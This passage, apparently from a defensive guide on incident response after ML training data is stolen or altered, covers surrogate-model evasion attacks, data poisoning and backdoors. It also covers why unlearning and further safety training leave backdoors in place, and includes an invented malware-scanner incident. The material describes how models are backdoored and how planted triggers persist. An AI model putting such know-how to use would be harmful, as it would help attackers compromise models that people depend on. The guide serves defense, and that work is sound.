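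All these tests require access to the thief's model. A company that sells a copied model has to let people use it, but an attacker preparing an evasion attack can keep the surrogate private. Watermarks and dataset inference are therefore more useful in ownership disputes than against evasion.

### Was the data read, written or both?

A team can usually detect changes to stored records by comparing them with a signed manifest that the intruder couldn't alter. It can rarely prove that nobody read the records, because logs may be incomplete and copying doesn't change the records. It is safest to assume that the intruder read everything the stolen account had access to, and to test for changes.

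| | Read | Written |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model | Unchanged, but possibly easier to fool | Possibly poisoned, if its training came after the first change |
| Retraining on the same data | Leaves the thief's advantage mostly intact | Puts the poison back |
| Main task | Make attacks prepared on the stolen data fail more often | Return to verified data and replace the affected models |
| What remains afterwards | The thief still has the data | Any poison that the team failed to find |

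If training data has been both leaked and altered, the team should deal with the alterations first. Measures against the leak have to protect the replacement model, so testing them on the poisoned one would waste time.

While the answer is unknown, the team should:

1. Copy the logs, dataset and models as they are, before anyone corrects anything.
2. Cancel the credentials the intruder used, and any that the data contains.
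3. Stop all training, including automatic retraining.
4. Keep the deployed model only if its training finished before the earliest possible intrusion. Otherwise, go back to an older model or require a person to approve important decisions.

Delaying a training run for a few days usually costs little, but running it too soon could poison a clean model.

### Reducing the value of a leak

A team whose training data has leaked can only make attacks built on the stolen data less reliable. Unlike a password, which can be replaced with an unrelated one, a dataset has to be replaced with one that describes the same task, so a model trained on either dataset will learn many of the same patterns.

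| Measure | Cost | Likely effect on transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | One training run | Small, unless the attacker had fitted inputs to the old model |
| New architecture | One training run and some engineering | Sometimes large, but the attacker can try several architectures |
| New data | Collection, labelling and training | Mixed results, with more promise where data is scarce |
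| Adversarial training | Often 3 to 30 times the usual training time, and some accuracy | The strongest evidence, mainly for the kinds of change used in training |
| Several models together | Running every model on each input | Depends on whether they fail on the same inputs |
| Query limits | Inconvenience to users | None directly, but attackers can test fewer inputs |
| Human review | Staff time for each input | None on the model, though a person may catch its mistake |

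Retraining the model with a new random seed does little against a thief who stole only the data, because the thief never had the old seed. In Katzir and Elovici's experiment, the surrogate and target models already had different seeds, and some attacks built on the surrogate still worked on the targets.

Evidence is mixed on whether changing the model's architecture helps. In tests by Alecci and colleagues, many attacks barely worked across architectures. But Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates kept their advantage even when the target came from a different architecture family. A thief with the data can train such surrogates, so a new architecture alone is not a reliable defense.

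New data can at most remove the advantage an attacker gets from having the exact records. With the invented figures from the leak-premium test, that would lower the attacker's success from 62% to 54%. Richards and colleagues found that shared records helped attackers on datasets with 100 classes but not on CIFAR-10, so the expense of new data might achieve nothing.

In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's comparison, an attack that used the training data mostly failed against an adversarially trained model. Adversarial training protects less when the attacker uses robust surrogate models and makes larger changes to the inputs, as Awad and colleagues did.

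Combining several models by majority vote can make attacks more likely to succeed. If an attack evades each of three models 62% of the time, and their failures are independent, it evades at least two of them 68% of the time. Blocking a file when any of the three models flags it would cut the attack's success rate to 24%. But if each model raises false alarms on 1% of harmless files, together they could raise them on nearly 3%. The models' failures also usually aren't independent, because an attack that evades one model often evades others.

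Query limits and human review are quick to introduce. Reviewers should check inputs on which the model is unsure, a random sample of inputs, and any input where a mistake would be serious. Checking only the unsure cases isn't enough, because a good transfer attack makes the model confidently wrong.

These transfer experiments all used image classifiers in laboratories, and none involved a real leak. They are weak evidence about malware or text classifiers, so a team should repeat the leak-premium test on each proposed replacement before paying for it.

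### Recovering from altered data

The team should first find the last version of the dataset that it can verify. That version must predate the earliest possible intrusion, even if it has a valid signature. The team should then train a new model on that version from fresh parameters, since continuing from the old model could preserve the effects of the poisoned data.

Removing only the bad records that investigators have found is riskier. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that retraining fails if unidentified poison remains in the data. If an attacker planted 1,500 documents and the team found 80% of them, 300 would remain, more than the 250 that were enough to poison models in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

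The altered records may reveal the backdoor's trigger. The team should look for any unusual feature the records share, add it to other inputs, and compare the old and new models' answers. A general backdoor scan is also worthwhile, though a clean result doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

Every model derived from the altered data is suspect too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that bad data can compromise not only the model trained on it but also models built on that model. These later models include fine-tuned versions and smaller models trained on the original model's answers. If the original model labelled or filtered data for another project, the team should check that project as well.

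### Why unlearning and safety training are poor substitutes

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records from a model without fully retraining it. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines success as producing a model nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without those records.

The file scanner can remove the effect of a false file exactly. With one false file at (8,8), the average of the five files labeled harmless is (2.8,2.8). Multiplying by five gives a total of 14 for each coordinate, subtracting the false file leaves 6, and dividing by four restores the correct average of 1.5. A neural network has no such total, because each training step depends on the parameters that earlier steps produced.

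Yoon and colleagues warn that many methods described as unlearning only stop a language model from giving certain answers. Rewording the question or training the model a little more can bring the answers back. Similarly, a method that only blocks the response to a known trigger could leave the backdoor in place.

Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, conclude that current unlearning methods offer limited benefit over retraining. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), they found that traces of the attack remain in the model's internal representations and decision boundary. *MUBox* (2025) reports better results on CIFAR-10. Given the full list of 5,000 poisoned images, most methods removed a backdoor and kept the model accurate, but five did not. After an attack with false labels, two methods kept the model accurate but failed to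 remove the labels' influence.

Investigators rarely have a full list of the poisoned records. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues found that even advanced methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data didn't reliably identify those records. Unlearning may still help if no clean version of the data survives. Schoepf and Foster designed an unlearning method for cases where investigators have found only some of the poisoned records. The average loss of accuracy was 1.41% with their method, compared with 5.68% with an earlier one.

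Attackers can also exploit unlearning. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) planted a weak signal during training, then activated it by having the model unlearn harmless records. A team should examine deletion requests that arrive during an incident.

Further safety training has a similar weakness. It left Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor dormant but still present, and Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived several kinds of training on clean data.

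### An invented incident

Suppose a company trains a malware scanner on two million files. On the first of each month, the company signs a manifest and then retrains the scanner. Two contractors label files, and each one's copy contains a different fake database login.

On Monday 9 March, an alert shows that someone has tried the login from contractor B's copy of the dataset. Nobody has an honest reason to use that login, so the team responds as if the data has been stolen. It saves the logs, dataset and models, cancels B's access and stops the next training run.

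By noon, B has traced the intrusion to a password stolen on 20 February. According to the logs, the intruder downloaded 380,000 files. The account also had permission to change labels. B's staff change labels every day, so malicious edits would look like ordinary work, and the team does not know whether anyone changed the data.

The deployed model dates from 1 March, after the theft, so the team no longer relies on it alone. The February model predates the theft but wasn't trained on the newest malware. The team runs both and blocks any file that either one flags, accepting more false alarms for a few days.

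On Tuesday, the team compares B's labels with the 1 February manifest and finds 1,240 changes. B's staff recognise 1,180 of them. The other 60 relabelled malicious files as "harmless", and all 60 files contain the same rare string. The team adds that string to 500 malicious files that both models normally catch. The March model now labels 430 of them harmless and the February model only 4, so the intruder has planted a backdoor.

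The team withdraws the March model and a phone version trained on its answers. It keeps the February model in service and has analysts check files from unfamiliar publishers. It also searches customers' files for the string, because the March model may already have let some malware through.

The intruder may have made other changes, so the team doesn't just correct the 60 labels. It discards everything B added or changed after 1 February, about 0.5% of the dataset, including 9,000 new files. It trains a new model from fresh parameters rather than using unlearning, because it can't be sure it has found all the poison. The new model is ready by Friday. It passes 5 of the 500 files with the string, and a wider scan finds no other trigger.

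The thief still has the 380,000 files, so the team tests how much they help an attacker against the new model. Attacks developed on surrogate models trained on those files succeed 44% of the time, compared with 31% for surrogates trained on public malware collections. Changing the new model's architecture lowers the 44% to 39%. Adversarial training lowers it to 25% but raises false alarms from 0.1% to 0.4% of harmless files. The team decides to use an adversarially trained model as a second check only on files from unfamiliar publishers, where a false alarm does less harm. It also limits the number of verdicts each account can request.

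The scanner returns to full service on 19 March, with a new phone version made from the clean model. B gets new credentials and a new canary, since the thief knows the old canary.

### Errors that prolong an incident

Restoring the most recent backup would have brought the backdoor back, because the 1 March dataset already contained the false labels, even though its signature was genuine. If someone had corrected those labels without first saving a copy, the team might never have found the string that the mislabelled examples shared. If the team had forgotten the phone version, customers would still have been exposed after the main scanner was clean.

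Responders have lost time in other ways during real incidents. LiteLLM's developers deleted their exposed key without cancelling it, and Fireworks AI took about a month to report that its attacker had reached customers' datasets. While a company investigates, it should tell customers what it has not ruled out, so that they can cancel credentials and pause training.
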